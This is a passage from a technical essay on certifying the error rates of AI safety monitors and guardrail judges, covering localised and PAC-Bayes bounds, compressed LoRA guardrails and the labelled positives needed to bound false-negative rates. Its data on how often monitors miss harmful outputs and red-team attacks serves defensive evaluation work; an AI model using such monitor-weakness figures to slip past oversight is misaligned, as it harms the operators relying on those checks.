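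For richer classes, the crossing occurs at a larger number of labels. With 1,000 candidates, Theorem 4.1 and Massart's lemma limit the error rate of a candidate with no observed errors to about 68,000/n. This limit is vacuous below 68,000 labels and beats the union bound with Hoeffding's inequality only above about 930 million labels. A direct estimate of the local complexity could improve on Massart's lemma, but the union bound with exact binomial limits gives 9.9/n without one.

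These figures apply to one set of published constants and are weak evidence about localisation in general. Bartlett and colleagues aimed for the right rate and write that there is no reason to think the constants in their data-dependent excess-loss theorem are optimal.

### Fast rates with small constants

Because of its constants, a VC bound with a fast rate can be looser than one with a slow rate. Vapnik's relative deviation bound limits the gap between population and empirical error, divided by the square root of the population error. Like the localised bound, it shrinks at a fast rate when the classifier makes no errors. In the earlier example of VC dimension 50 and 2,000 labels without an error, Leboeuf and colleagues calculate this bound as 54.7%, compared with 37.0% for Vapnik's standard bound, which shrinks at a slow rate. By their formulas, the fast-rate bound becomes tighter at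 about 5,100 labels, when both are near 25%.

Portier (2026), in *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes*, reduces a factor of 4 in the fast-rate bound to 3. That factor is inside a logarithm, so the limit falls only from 54.7% to 54.6%. The larger obstacle to a tighter limit is another factor of 4, which multiplies the whole logarithm.

Leboeuf and colleagues make a bigger improvement by avoiding approximations. They pool the real sample with an imagined second one, as in symmetrisation, and consider every way of splitting it. If a classifier makes a given number of errors on the pool, the hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probability that at most k of them land in the real sample. The bound uses the smallest number of pooled errors for which this probability is at most δ/(4Π), where Π is the growth function at the size of the pool.

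Earlier proofs used an imagined sample of the same size as the real one. Leboeuf and colleagues choose its size to minimise the bound, which gives 6,970 imagined examples for 2,000 real ones. Across 880 settings, this choice tightened the bound by 8% to 10%. In the example above, the best earlier bound, by Catoni, gives 30.0%. The bound by Leboeuf and colleagues gives 16.5% for a whole class of dimension 50, which is lower than the 19.2% Corollary 5.1 gives for a single classifier. With 100,000 labels and no errors, a simplified version of their formula gives about 0.64%.

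An operator who wants a fast rate for a class of known VC dimension therefore does not need local Rademacher complexity. Its distinctive advantage is that it measures the class's complexity on the actual inputs, where the class may be much simpler than its VC dimension suggests.

### When localisation can help

That advantage depends on the class being small near its good members, which is clearly not the case for large neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that they can fit random signs, which makes the global Rademacher bound uninformative. Localisation does not help. For any draw of the signs, some network errs on exactly the examples with a plus sign, about half of the sample. Multiplying its error indicator by √(2r) reduces its mean square to about r, and its average product with the signs is then about √(r/2). The local complexity is therefore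 at least about √(r/2), so its fixed point is at least about 1/2 as long as the class can fit every labelling of the sample. The bound multiplies this fixed point by 6K, which makes it vacuous even without the other constants.

At the other extreme are lines through the origin of a plane, whose penalty contains no ln n when one of them is perfect. Kontorovich and Larsen extend this result to lines that make errors. Apart from constants, the gap between population and empirical error is then at most

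√(êrr · (ln(1/δ) + ln ln n)/n) + (ln(1/δ) + ln ln n)/n

The ln ln n term comes from covering all error levels at once and is provably unavoidable, but it is only about 2 at n = 2,000. If the line need not pass through the origin, the gap for some distributions has an extra factor of about √(ln(1/êrr)), as in the general VC bound. So whether a class is small near its good members can depend on a minor detail of its definition.

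Localised bounds are most promising for infinite classes with quickly decaying eigenvalues, very low error rates and hundreds of thousands of labels. With only a few thousand labels, a finite list of candidates, or an error rate of several percent, the union bound or a numerically tight VC bound is the better choice. An operator with hundreds of thousands of labels can also hold some out. If the monitor makes no errors on ten thousand held-out examples, this certifies an error rate of at most 0.03%, whatever class the monitor came from.

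### Estimating the complexity from random signs

Both global and local Rademacher bounds need an average over all possible signs, which a computer can only estimate from a limited number of draws. Pellegrina (2021), in *Sharper convergence bounds of Monte Carlo Rademacher Averages through Self-Bounding functions*, studies how large the error of this estimate can be. When the functions being averaged are error indicators, the standard allowance for this error with t draws is √(2 ln(1/δ)/(tn)), no matter how rarely the classifiers err. Adding draws reduces the allowance but can take a lot of computation, because each draw requires a search for the best-fitting classifier.

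Pellegrina uses the fact that the Monte Carlo estimate is self-bounding. A function has this property if the effects of changing its inputs one at a time add up to no more than a multiple of the function's own value plus a constant. A small function of this kind also varies little. With M for the estimate, v for the largest Pₙf² in the class and u = ln(1/δ)/(tn), the new allowance is

2u + √(4u² + 4(M + v) · u)

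For 1,000 classifiers that each err on at most 1% of 2,000 examples, Massart's lemma gives a complexity of 0.83 percentage points. If the estimated complexity equals that value, the standard allowance is 5.5 points for one draw and 0.55 for 100 draws, while the new allowance is 1.4 and 0.11. Shifting the error indicators to be symmetric around zero would halve the standard allowance, but the new one would still be smaller. Theorem 4.1 multiplies the complexity by 20, so even the new allowance adds 2.2 points to ψ̂ with 100 draws.

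Pellegrina compares the bounds in simulations that assume a million examples and particular complexities, not on real data. There, if the classifiers err on at most one example in 10,000, the standard allowance for a single draw is about 0.24 percentage points and the new one is about 0.005.

*SILVAN* (2021) applies Monte Carlo Rademacher averages to a problem in network analysis, estimating how often each node lies on the shortest paths between others. It divides the functions into groups by variance and calculates a separate bound for each group, because a single bound for all of them can be very loose for most. This is a simple form of localisation, and its constants are small. With g groups, largest variance v and complexity R in a group, and s = ln(4g/δ), the margin for that group is

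2R + √(2s · (v + 4R)/n) + s/(3n)

The monitor's operator could sort candidates into ten groups by their errors on an older labelled sample. For a group with error rates of at most 1% and a complexity of 0.83 points, 2,000 new labels would give a margin of 3.5 points. The global bound with Massart's lemma gives a margin of 11.0 points for 1,000 candidates. Theorem 4.1 is vacuous at this sample size.

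Much recent work still uses localisation to prove rates. *Elite-Driven Support Vector Machines for Classification* (2026) improves a bound for a new type of support vector machine from order 1/√n to 1/n under a low-noise condition, but leaves the constants unspecified. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives constants for the local complexity of a common way to fine-tune large models, which trains a small low-rank correction to the weights. With all scale factors in its formula set to 1, the fixed point for a rank-8 correction in dimension 4,096 stays above 1 until the sample reaches about 760 million examples.

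*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) compares bounds on real data, using linear classifiers trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but its Rademacher bound is global. With a sigmoid loss, the PAC-Bayes bound is tighter than the Rademacher bound at moderate limits on the size of the weights and about equal at larger ones.

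## Can PAC-Bayes bounds certify large models from few labels?

The Occam bound, unlike a uniform bound, gives each classifier its own penalty, but it works only for classifiers that can be listed. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to classifiers with real-valued parameters. Researchers have used these bounds to certify fine-tuned language models on the same examples the models were trained on.

### A bound on a distribution over classifiers

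The operator fixes a distribution π over classifiers, the prior, before seeing the sample. After training, the operator picks a second distribution ρ, the posterior, in any way at all. Despite the names, π need not express anyone's beliefs and ρ need not follow from Bayes' rule. To judge an output, the operator draws a classifier at random from ρ and uses its verdict. Write err(ρ, P) and êrr(ρ, S) for the average population error and the average empirical error under ρ. The penalty depends on how far ρ has moved from π, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

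KL(ρ ‖ π) = E [ln(ρ(h)/π(h))], with h drawn from ρ

This is zero if ρ equals π, and it grows as ρ concentrates on classifiers that were unlikely under π. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

kl(êrr(ρ, S) ‖ err(ρ, P)) ≤ C/n, where C = KL(ρ ‖ π) + ln(ξ(n)/δ)

The left-hand side is the binary relative entropy from the held-out bounds, and we invert it in the same way to get a limit. For ξ(n) we can use 2 + √(2n), which *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023) derives from work by Maurer. Langford uses the larger n + 1. The proof takes four steps.

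1. For one fixed classifier, the average of exp(n · kl(êrr ‖ err)) over samples is at most ξ(n), whatever the classifier's error rate.

2. Since π does not depend on the sample, averaging over π as well leaves this limit unchanged. By Markov's inequality, the π-average of the exponential is then at most ξ(n)/δ, except on a fraction δ of samples.

3. For any function g and any ρ, the ρ-average of g is at most KL(ρ ‖ π) plus the logarithm of the π-average of exp(g). Setting g to n · kl replaces the average over π with an average over ρ.

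4. Because kl is convex, its value at the average errors is at most its average value.

Only the second step is probabilistic, and it does not involve ρ. The bound therefore holds for all posteriors at once, so the operator can search for a good one as long as they like.

### The Catoni form and the fast rate

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues rewrite the bound so that the error rate stands alone on one side. For any α > 0, kl(q ‖ p) is at least −αq − ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−α))) when p is above q, and the best α gives equality. Substituting this into the bound, solving for p and writing λ = αn gives

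err(ρ, P) ≤ min over λ > 0 of [1 − exp(−(λ · êrr(ρ, S) + C)/n)] / [1 − exp(−λ/n)]

Catoni's 2007 bound has the same structure without the ln ξ(n) inside C, but it holds only for a λ chosen before seeing the data. The optimised form holds for every λ at once, so the operator can pick the best one afterwards without dividing δ among the candidates. It gives exactly the same limit as kl inversion.

If the empirical error is zero, letting λ grow gives a limit of 1 − exp(−C/n), which is at most C/n. For other error rates, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a simpler and slightly looser version:

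err(ρ, P) ≤ êrr(ρ, S) + √(2 · êrr(ρ, S) · C/n) + C/n

This bound has the same form as a localised Rademacher bound and the same fast rate at low error, but its constants are 1 and √2, while the published localised bounds have constants in the tens or hundreds. Whether the certificate is useful then depends almost entirely on the divergence.

The divergence can be small even when a classifier has many parameters. Langford uses linear classifiers with a standard Gaussian prior over the weights. The posterior is the same Gaussian moved a distance μ in the direction of the learned weights, so the divergence is μ²/2 regardless of the number of features. Suppose each of 2,000 examples has a normalised margin of 0.5, meaning that the cosine of the angle between its features and the learned weights is 0.5 in the correct direction. At μ = 7, the divergence is 24.5, weights drawn from the posterior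 misclassify about 0.02% of the examples, and the 95% limit on their error rate is 1.7%.

That limit applies to a monitor that draws new random weights for each output, which few operators would want. The learned weights err only on outputs where the random weights err at least half the time, so their population error is at most twice the limit, or 3.4%.

### How a code becomes a penalty

Operators usually deploy one fixed monitor, so the natural posterior puts all its probability on a single classifier h. Its divergence from the prior π is then ln(1/π(h)), so the bound depends on how π is chosen.

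One way to set the weights is to fix in advance a code that writes each classifier as a string of bits. If no valid string is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−length) add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so the operator can use 2^(−length) as each classifier's weight. The penalty is then ln 2 times the length, or about 0.69 per bit. With 792 labels and no errors, each extra bit raises the limit by a little under 0.09 percentage points.

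Anything the operator fixes before seeing the sample, including billions of base model weights, adds nothing to the code length, because the code only has to describe what changed. Choosing one of 1,000 prepared prompts takes 10 bits. But if the operator reads the examples and then writes a new 300-character prompt, describing it takes 2,400 bits at eight bits a character. With 792 labels, the limit on the error rate would then be 88%, even if the new prompt produced no errors on them.

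A code can also describe a classifier by referring to training examples. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) reviews sample compression, which applies to methods such as support vector machines, where a few training examples determine the classifier. Naming ten examples out of 792 takes about 74 bits, and the empirical error is measured on the other 782.

For a single classifier, PAC-Bayes has no advantage over the Occam bound. Langford points out that the two bounds differ only in an extra logarithmic term, which makes the PAC-Bayes bound slightly looser.

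### From small networks to language models

Dziugaite and Roy brought PAC-Bayes to wide attention in 2017 with non-vacuous bounds for neural networks that had random weights and many more parameters than training examples. Zhou and colleagues (2019) instead measured complexity by the code length of a compressed network. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues got tighter bounds from this approach by training in a small subspace of the parameters and rounding the result. In 2024, they bounded how well a language model predicts the next token.

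Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify the accuracy of billion-parameter models tuned on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The penalty depends on the final model and not on the method used to find it, so they first train a teacher with no tight restriction on its size, then train a much more compressible student to imitate it. The guaranteed accuracy is within 6% to 11% of the tuned models' measured accuracy. The students keep 84% to 97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning.

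### Certifying safety judges

Lamb and colleagues apply a compression bound to the problem in the running example. They fine-tune five guardrail models, two versions of Llama Guard 3 and three of Qwen3Guard, which range from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The four benchmarks contain prompts or responses that people or other annotators have marked as safe or unsafe, and their training sets range from 792 to 300,567 examples. They train each model on the full training set and measure its empirical error on the same examples.

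The result depends on the form of fine-tuning. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the model and adds a product of two thin trainable matrices to each weight matrix. Together these additions are called an adaptor. After rounding and compression, the adaptors take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, the largest benchmark. Even if the judge made no errors on the 300,567 examples, the shortest adaptor would give an upper limit on the error rate of about 85%. Lamb and colleagues report a vacuous bound for ordinary LoRA in every case.

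LoRA-GT builds on an earlier method called TinyLoRA. Each layer of the model has as few as one trainable number, which multiplies a fixed random change to that layer's weights. Rounding turns each number into −1, 0 or +1 times a scale. Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so with one number per layer, the rounded numbers take 64 bits. LoRA-GT uses a single 16-bit scale for the whole model, which brings the total to 80 bits. A separate scale for each layer would add 512 bits instead of 16.

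The table gives the range across the five models. Test errors were measured with the rounded adaptors on separate test examples, and the last column is the 95% limit for LoRA-GT.

| Benchmark | Training labels | LoRA test error | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-GT certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
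| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

The certificates are at most 1.8 points above the test error on BeaverTails, but about twice the test error or more on Egida. Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier score, the squared difference between a judge's predicted probability and the label. LoRA-GT has the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss.

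The judges with tighter certificates are less accurate. For the same model, LoRA-GT's error rate is 3.1 to 9.2 percentage points higher than ordinary LoRA's on the Egida test examples, and 2.1 to 6.7 points higher on BeaverTails. The error rate of some judges nearly doubles on Egida, though Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as generally slight.

### What 80 bits cost

We can recompute the Egida limit from the formulas. The code must include its own length so that a decoder can find where it ends, which adds 11 bits to an 80-bit code. The divergence is therefore at most 91 · ln 2, or 63.1. With n = 792 and δ = 0.05, ln(ξ(n)/δ) is 6.7, so C = 69.8 and C/n = 0.088. This calculation omits the few bits that the full procedure needs for the random seed and the choices of compressor and configuration.

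| Empirical error | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80-bit adaptor, 792 training labels | 8.4% | 19.4% | 26.9% | 39.6% |
| The same, with Hoeffding's square root | 21.0% | 26.0% | 31.0% | 41.0% |
| Any judge, 79 held-out labels | 3.7% | 13.3% | 20.2% | 32.3% |

With no errors, the kl form gives a limit of 8.4%, well under half the square-root form's limit. At an empirical error of 20%, the two forms give nearly the same limit, close to 40%. The fast rate therefore helps little on Egida, where the judges err on 14% to 20% of test examples.

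Extra bits raise the limit less when there are more labels. Storing each of the 32 numbers with four bits instead of two adds 64 bits. At an empirical error of 20%, this raises the limit from 39.6% to 45.9% with Egida's 792 labels, but only from 20.9% to 21.1% with BeaverTails' 300,567. Consistent with this, Lamb and colleagues find that, on average, two bits give the tightest certificates on the two small benchmarks and four bits on the two large ones, where the harm from coarser rounding outweighs the benefit of using fewer bits.

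Adapting a guardrail can also worsen its certificate even when it makes the guardrail more accurate. An operator who commits to an unmodified guardrail in advance can treat all 792 labels as a held-out sample. If that guardrail erred on 35% of them, its exact limit would be about 38%. If an 80-bit adaptor cut the errors to 20%, the limit would rise to 39.6%.

Bazinet and colleagues offer a way to certify the more accurate judge without compressing it. If a large judge f and a simple surrogate h give the same verdict, they are either both right or both wrong, so

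err(f, P) ≤ err(h, P) + Pr[f(x) ≠ h(x)]

Estimating the last term needs only unlabelled outputs, and the monitor's operator has plenty of those. But the surrogate has to agree closely with the judge. If they disagreed on 10% of 10,000 unlabelled outputs, the limit on their disagreement would be 10.5%. Adding the surrogate's limit of 39.6% gives a combined limit of about 50%, which may fail with probability up to 2δ.

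### Training-set certificates against held-out labels

The values in the last row of the table are lower than those in the first at every error rate, although the last row uses a tenth as many labels. When the empirical errors are equal, a held-out sample gives the same limit as the PAC-Bayes bound if ln(1/δ) divided by the sample's size equals C/n. For the 80-bit adaptor, this requires 34 held-out labels.

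Lamb and colleagues compare PAC-Bayes bounds with held-out limits on trained judges, holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. PAC-Bayes is tighter when they hold out very little, by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. Beating the held-out limit is a weak standard at the bottom of the range, since 0.1% of the Egida sample is less than one example. The held-out limits become tighter at around 10%, which is about 79 labels on Egida and 134 on OpenAI Moderation, and at around 1% on Aegis, which is about 290. On BeaverTails the two methods stay within 3 points of each other.

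They compute the held-out limits by kl inversion, which is looser than the exact binomial method and so makes holding out labels look less effective than it is. With 16 errors in 79 labels, kl inversion gives a limit of 32.6%, while the exact binomial limit is about 29%.

The same is true on their Egida test set, whose 196 examples played no part in training or choosing the LoRA-GT judges. The judge based on Qwen3Guard 8B made 31 errors, which gives an exact limit of about 21%, while its PAC-Bayes certificate is 36.0%. Ordinary LoRA on the same model made 19 errors. Lamb and colleagues report whichever LoRA configuration did best on the test set, so δ has to cover all the candidates, but the limit is still below 17%. A judge with a vacuous PAC-Bayes bound therefore gets a better certificate than any of the compressed judges, using 196 extra labels.

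The argument for PAC-Bayes is that those labels could have improved the judge. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, by Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), tests this with only 30 to 60 examples, on simulated one-dimensional problems where they could optimise the learning method separately for each kind of bound. The exact binomial limit gave the tightest certificates, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing, but those classifiers had roughly twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes ones at the same split. An operator with so few labels may therefore prefer PAC-Bayes, accepting a looser certificate to get a more accurate classifier.

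With several hundred labels, the loss in accuracy from holding some out may be much smaller. In one comparison with Llama Guard 3 1B, Lamb and colleagues chose LoRA-GT settings either by the tightest certificate or by the fewest errors on a held-out tenth of the data. The judges chosen on held-out data trained on only 90% of the examples, yet their average test error was 20.9%, against 21.7% for those chosen by certificate. On Egida, a shorter adaptor had a tighter certificate than a longer one, but its test error was 20.4%, against 16.8% for the longer one.

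An operator can also combine the two methods. Foong and colleagues use the first part of the sample to choose the prior, all of it to choose the posterior, and only the second part to compute the bound. An operator could train an ordinary LoRA judge on half of the labels, treat it as the new base model, and describe any later adjustment with a short code. If there is no adjustment, the divergence is zero and the result is a held-out certificate with a small extra logarithmic term.

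An operator who can spare one or two hundred random labels should usually hold them out, because the certificate is then valid however the judge was trained. PAC-Bayes is more useful when the operator needs even those labels for training, or has already trained on everything and the change to the base model has a very short description. Lamb and colleagues also see PAC-Bayes as a way to study why some judges generalise well. A held-out limit cannot help with that, because it depends only on the error count and the sample size.

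### What the certificate covers

The base model must not have learned from the certification sample. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware that the benchmarks were in the guardrails' training data. If the benchmarks were included, the code would not count everything the judge had learned from those labels, and the guarantee would fail.

Each certificate also applies only to the generator and prompts behind its benchmark. The BeaverTails responses come from one model, Alpaca-7B, and the Egida responses come from a mixture of ten. A certificate for the mixture does not apply to any one of the ten alone, or to a newer system.

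Finally, all of these limits apply to total error, and misses add little to total error when harm is rare. At the running example's base rate of 0.1%, even the tightest certificate in the table, 16.9%, would not limit the false-negative rate.

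## How many labelled positives does a false-negative rate need?

A certificate on the false-negative rate (FNR) depends on n₊, the number of labelled positives, because harmless outputs provide no evidence about how often a monitor misses harmful ones. A larger total n helps only because it usually contains more positives.

Suppose a reviewer labels n random outputs and n₊ of them are harmful. Given the labels, those n₊ outputs are independent draws from the harmful outputs in the log, and the monitor misses each with probability FNR. The number of misses is binomial, so the exact (Clopper-Pearson) limit applies with n₊ in place of n. The limit holds for each value of n₊, so it does not matter that n₊ is random. If 10,000 random outputs contain ten harmful ones and the monitor catches all ten, the 95% limit on its FNR is still 26%.

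### The price of a 5% limit

If the monitor misses none of the n₊ labelled positives, the upper limit on its FNR is at most α when (1 − α)^n₊ ≤ δ. Certifying an FNR of at most 5% at 95% confidence therefore takes 59 positives. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding 59 positives by random sampling takes about 59,000 labels on average, and about 72,000 for a 95% chance of finding them. At the prices quoted earlier, 59,000 labels cost about $4,900 from crowd workers and about $490,000 from oncologists.

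A test that allows no misses also fails many good monitors. The example monitor has an FNR of 2%, well below 5%, but it catches all 59 harmful outputs only 30% of the time. Allowing a few misses makes the monitor more likely to pass but requires more labelled positives.

| Misses allowed | Positives for FNR ≤ 10% | Positives for FNR ≤ 5% | Positives for FNR ≤ 1% | Chance that a monitor with an FNR of 2% passes the 5% test |
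|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 | 30% |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 | 44% |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 | 55% |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 | 76% |

To give the monitor a 90% chance of passing the 5% test, the operator needs 311 positives and can allow nine misses. Finding that many positives by random sampling would take about 311,000 labels.

The operator has to choose a row before testing starts. Suppose the operator tests 59 positives, sees one miss, and extends the test to 93, hoping to see no more misses. A monitor with an FNR of exactly 5% would pass this two-stage test 7.5% of the time. Adding a third stage at 124 positives would raise that to 9.3%.

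### Why a total-error certificate does not help

Misses contribute p · FNR to total error, where p is the base rate, so the FNR is at most the total error divided by p. This limit is twice the total error on a balanced test set, but 1,000 times the total error at a base rate of 0.1%. Even if the operator knew the example monitor's total error of 0.904% exactly, the limit on its FNR at that base rate would be 904%.

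To certify an FNR of 5% this way, the operator would have to show that total error is at most 0.005%. That requires about 60,000 labelled examples on which the monitor makes no errors of either kind, but it would raise more than 500 false alarms on them.

Counting only the misses in a random sample is better, but the resulting limit on the FNR depends on the base rate. If 59,000 random outputs contain no misses, the probability that an output is both harmful and missed is at most 0.0051%, at 95% confidence. Dividing by a known base rate of 0.1% gives a limit of 5.1%. The operator usually has to estimate the base rate too, and finding 59 positives in 59,000 outputs shows only that it is at least 0.080%, also at 95% confidence. The limit on the FNR then rises to 6.4%, and because it combines two 95% limits, it may fail with probability up to 10%. Counting misses among the 59 positives gives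 a limit of 5% without needing the base rate.

### Choosing the threshold

If a monitor flags outputs by their score, a higher threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more harm, so the operator wants the highest threshold that keeps the false-negative rate within its limit. Choosing among candidates on the same data used for the certificate usually weakens it, but choosing the value of a single threshold does not.

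The simplest choice is the lowest score among the n₊ positives, which leaves no misses in the sample. Assume that the scores are continuous, and let q be the score below which a fraction α of all harmful outputs lie. The FNR exceeds α only if the threshold is above q, which requires all n₊ positives to score above q. So

P(FNR > α) = (1 − α)^n₊

This again gives 59 positives for a 5% limit. Choosing the threshold requires no union bound because a higher threshold misses every positive that a lower one misses, so a single check at q covers all the thresholds that are too high.

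The general rule comes from Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. Neyman-Pearson classification limits the more serious of two error rates and then makes the other as small as possible. In terms of the monitor, the operator sorts the positives' scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th lowest as the threshold, which misses k − 1 of them. The FNR exceeds α only if at most k − 1 positives score below q, so

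P(FNR > α) = Bin(n₊, k − 1, α)

The operator picks the largest k for which this is at most δ. Tied scores can only lower the probability. The table above therefore also applies here. With 208 positives, for example, the operator can use the sixth-lowest score. With fewer than 59, even the lowest score cannot guarantee an FNR of at most 5%.

A common shortcut is to pick the highest threshold at which the miss rate on the sample is within the limit. Tong and colleagues simulated this on 1,000 data sets of 1,000 examples each, with a 5% limit on the more serious error. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%, and five-fold cross-validation did no better. With 500 positives, the shortcut allows 25 misses, but the order-statistic rule allows only 16.

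*ConformalGuard* (2026) reports the same problem with the classes swapped, in language models that screen email for phishing. Thresholds set by ordinary methods missed a target false-positive rate of 1% by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and the worst exceeded it by 3.0 points. A conformal threshold, which also uses the rank of a score, stayed within the target.

The rule requires a scoring function trained on other data. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the minimum sample size applies only to the examples that set the threshold. When positives are few, though, using some for training still raises the lowest FNR that can be certified. Tong and colleagues analysed 6,365 historical records, of which only 60 preceded the start of a state-led mass killing. Their method uses half of these positives for training, and the remaining 30 cannot certify an FNR below 9.5% at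 95% confidence. With a random forest, they suggest an FNR limit of 20% at 90% confidence, if analysts accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other records. They chose this limit from a curve, but the guarantee at each point on the curve holds only if the rank was chosen in advance.

*Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes setting a threshold in this way from testing a finished detector. One published intrusion detector it examines missed one of 443 attacks. If its designers had fixed the detector before the test, the 95% upper limit on its FNR would be 1.1%, but they adjusted it after seeing the test results, so this limit is only hypothetical.

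An operator may also want to sort outputs into several levels of severity. *HNPclassifier* (2026) applies the order-statistic rule to ordered classes, setting thresholds in sequence to limit how often a serious case is assigned to a milder class.

### Learn then Test and conformal risk control

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the FNR exceeds α. If the threshold misses k of the n₊ labelled positives, the p-value is Bin(n₊, k, α), and a small enough p-value certifies the threshold.

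With 1,000 thresholds, the union bound raises the minimum from 59 positives to 194. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this increase. The operator tests the thresholds from lowest to highest, each at the full δ, and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it certifies the lowest bad one, which happens with probability at most δ. On a fine grid, it selects the same threshold as the order-statistic rule.

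Learn then Test is more useful for quantities that can rise and fall as the threshold changes, such as precision, and for limits on several error rates at once. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses it to choose a threshold for predicting robot failures. The threshold has to satisfy limits on both false alarms and failures not flagged early enough, and the method returns no threshold if none passes.

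Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, needs fewer positives but gives a weaker guarantee. For a monitor, it picks the highest threshold at which the number of misses k satisfies

(k + 1) / (n₊ + 1) ≤ α

With α = 5%, 19 positives and no misses are enough, because a new harmful output is equally likely to take any of the n₊ + 1 places in the ranking, and the monitor misses it only if it takes one of the lowest k + 1. The probability of a miss is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. With 19 positives, the FNR of the chosen threshold exceeds 5% in 38% of samples. More positives reduce the size of the excess but not how often it occurs. With 59, for example, the rule allows two misses, and the FNR exceeds 5% in 43% of samples.

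Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to set a threshold for outlining polyps in the gut, aiming to miss no more than 10% of each polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. This spread implies that many individual splits exceeded the 10% limit.

The method also requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold increases. Otherwise, the average loss can exceed the limit by almost any amount, although *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some losses that don't meet this requirement.

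*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of guarantee for monitors that check a language model's output as it appears. It suggests the high-probability kind when a single violation is serious and there are enough labelled examples. An operator who issues one certificate for one monitor is usually in that position, because they have drawn only one sample, and a good average over the others they might have drawn doesn't help them much.

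Any monitor can meet a limit on its FNR by flagging nearly everything, so neither guarantee makes a weak score useful. When Schirmer and colleagues limited false alarms instead, a monitor based on Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the successful attacks in a set of red-teaming conversations.

### When the monitor learned from the positives

If the operator also trained the monitor on the labelled positives, the certificate has to account for that. Every error on a harmful output is a miss, so a classifier's population error on harmful outputs is its FNR. The operator can therefore apply any of the earlier complexity bounds to the positives alone, with n₊ in place of n.

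The table shows what a 5% limit then takes if the monitor misses no positives in the sample.

| How the operator used the positives | Positives needed | Random labels at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only to test a fixed monitor | 59 | 59,000 |
| To choose among 1,000 monitors (union bound) | 194 | 194,000 |
| To train an 80-bit adaptor (PAC-Bayes) | about 1,370 | about 1.4 million |

The labelled negatives are still useful. Given the labels, they are independent of the positives, so the operator can use them to choose the list of candidates or the PAC-Bayes prior without weakening the FNR certificate. The operator can also use them to limit false alarms, which rules out a monitor that flags everything.

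Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, use PAC-Bayes to bound the false-negative rate of software that warns when a robot is about to fail. The robots are a drone that has to avoid obstacles and an arm that has to pick up a mug. They trained the predictors in simulation, with 10,000 environments for the drone's prior and another 10,000 for its posterior and bound. For the arm, each of these two sets had 5,000 environments.

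| Task | Robot's failure rate in simulation | Bound on the predictor's total error | The bound divided by the failure rate | Failures caught in real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, ordinary obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 51% | 2 of 2 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 30% | 9 of 9 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 70% | 4 of 4 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 58% | 6 of 7 |
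| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 29% | 11 of 12 |

The fourth column shows that converting a total-error bound gives a poor bound on the FNR, even when failures are common. The real trials don't constrain the FNR much either. Catching nine failures out of nine gives a 95% upper limit of 28% on the FNR, and catching two out of two gives 78%.

Farid and colleagues avoid the conversion with a bound that weights the two kinds of error separately. They report that the resulting FNR limits in simulation are close to the measured rates. Let N be the number of environments, p a lower estimate of the share in which the robot fails, and n₊ = pN. For the FNR of a predictor whose failures are the rarer class, the penalty is

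(5/3) · √((1 − p) · ln(2/δ) / n₊) + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2p · n₊))

They remark that reaching a given bound takes only a fixed number of examples from the rarer class. This is true of the first term, but the second has an extra p in the denominator. At a fixed n₊, the second term is therefore 1/√p times the penalty from applying the ordinary bound to the failures alone. This factor is about 2 for the drone with ordinary obstacles and about 32 at a base rate of 0.1%, so the operator should use the positives alone when harm is rare.

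Farid and colleagues also compare their approach with conformal prediction. In a toy problem with a 5% limit, the conformal predictors met the limit on average, but many individual predictors exceeded it. They say that a version with a high-probability guarantee is computationally intractable except in very simple settings. A monitor with one threshold is simple enough, because the guarantee only requires a different rank in the order-statistic rule.

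### Where the positives come from

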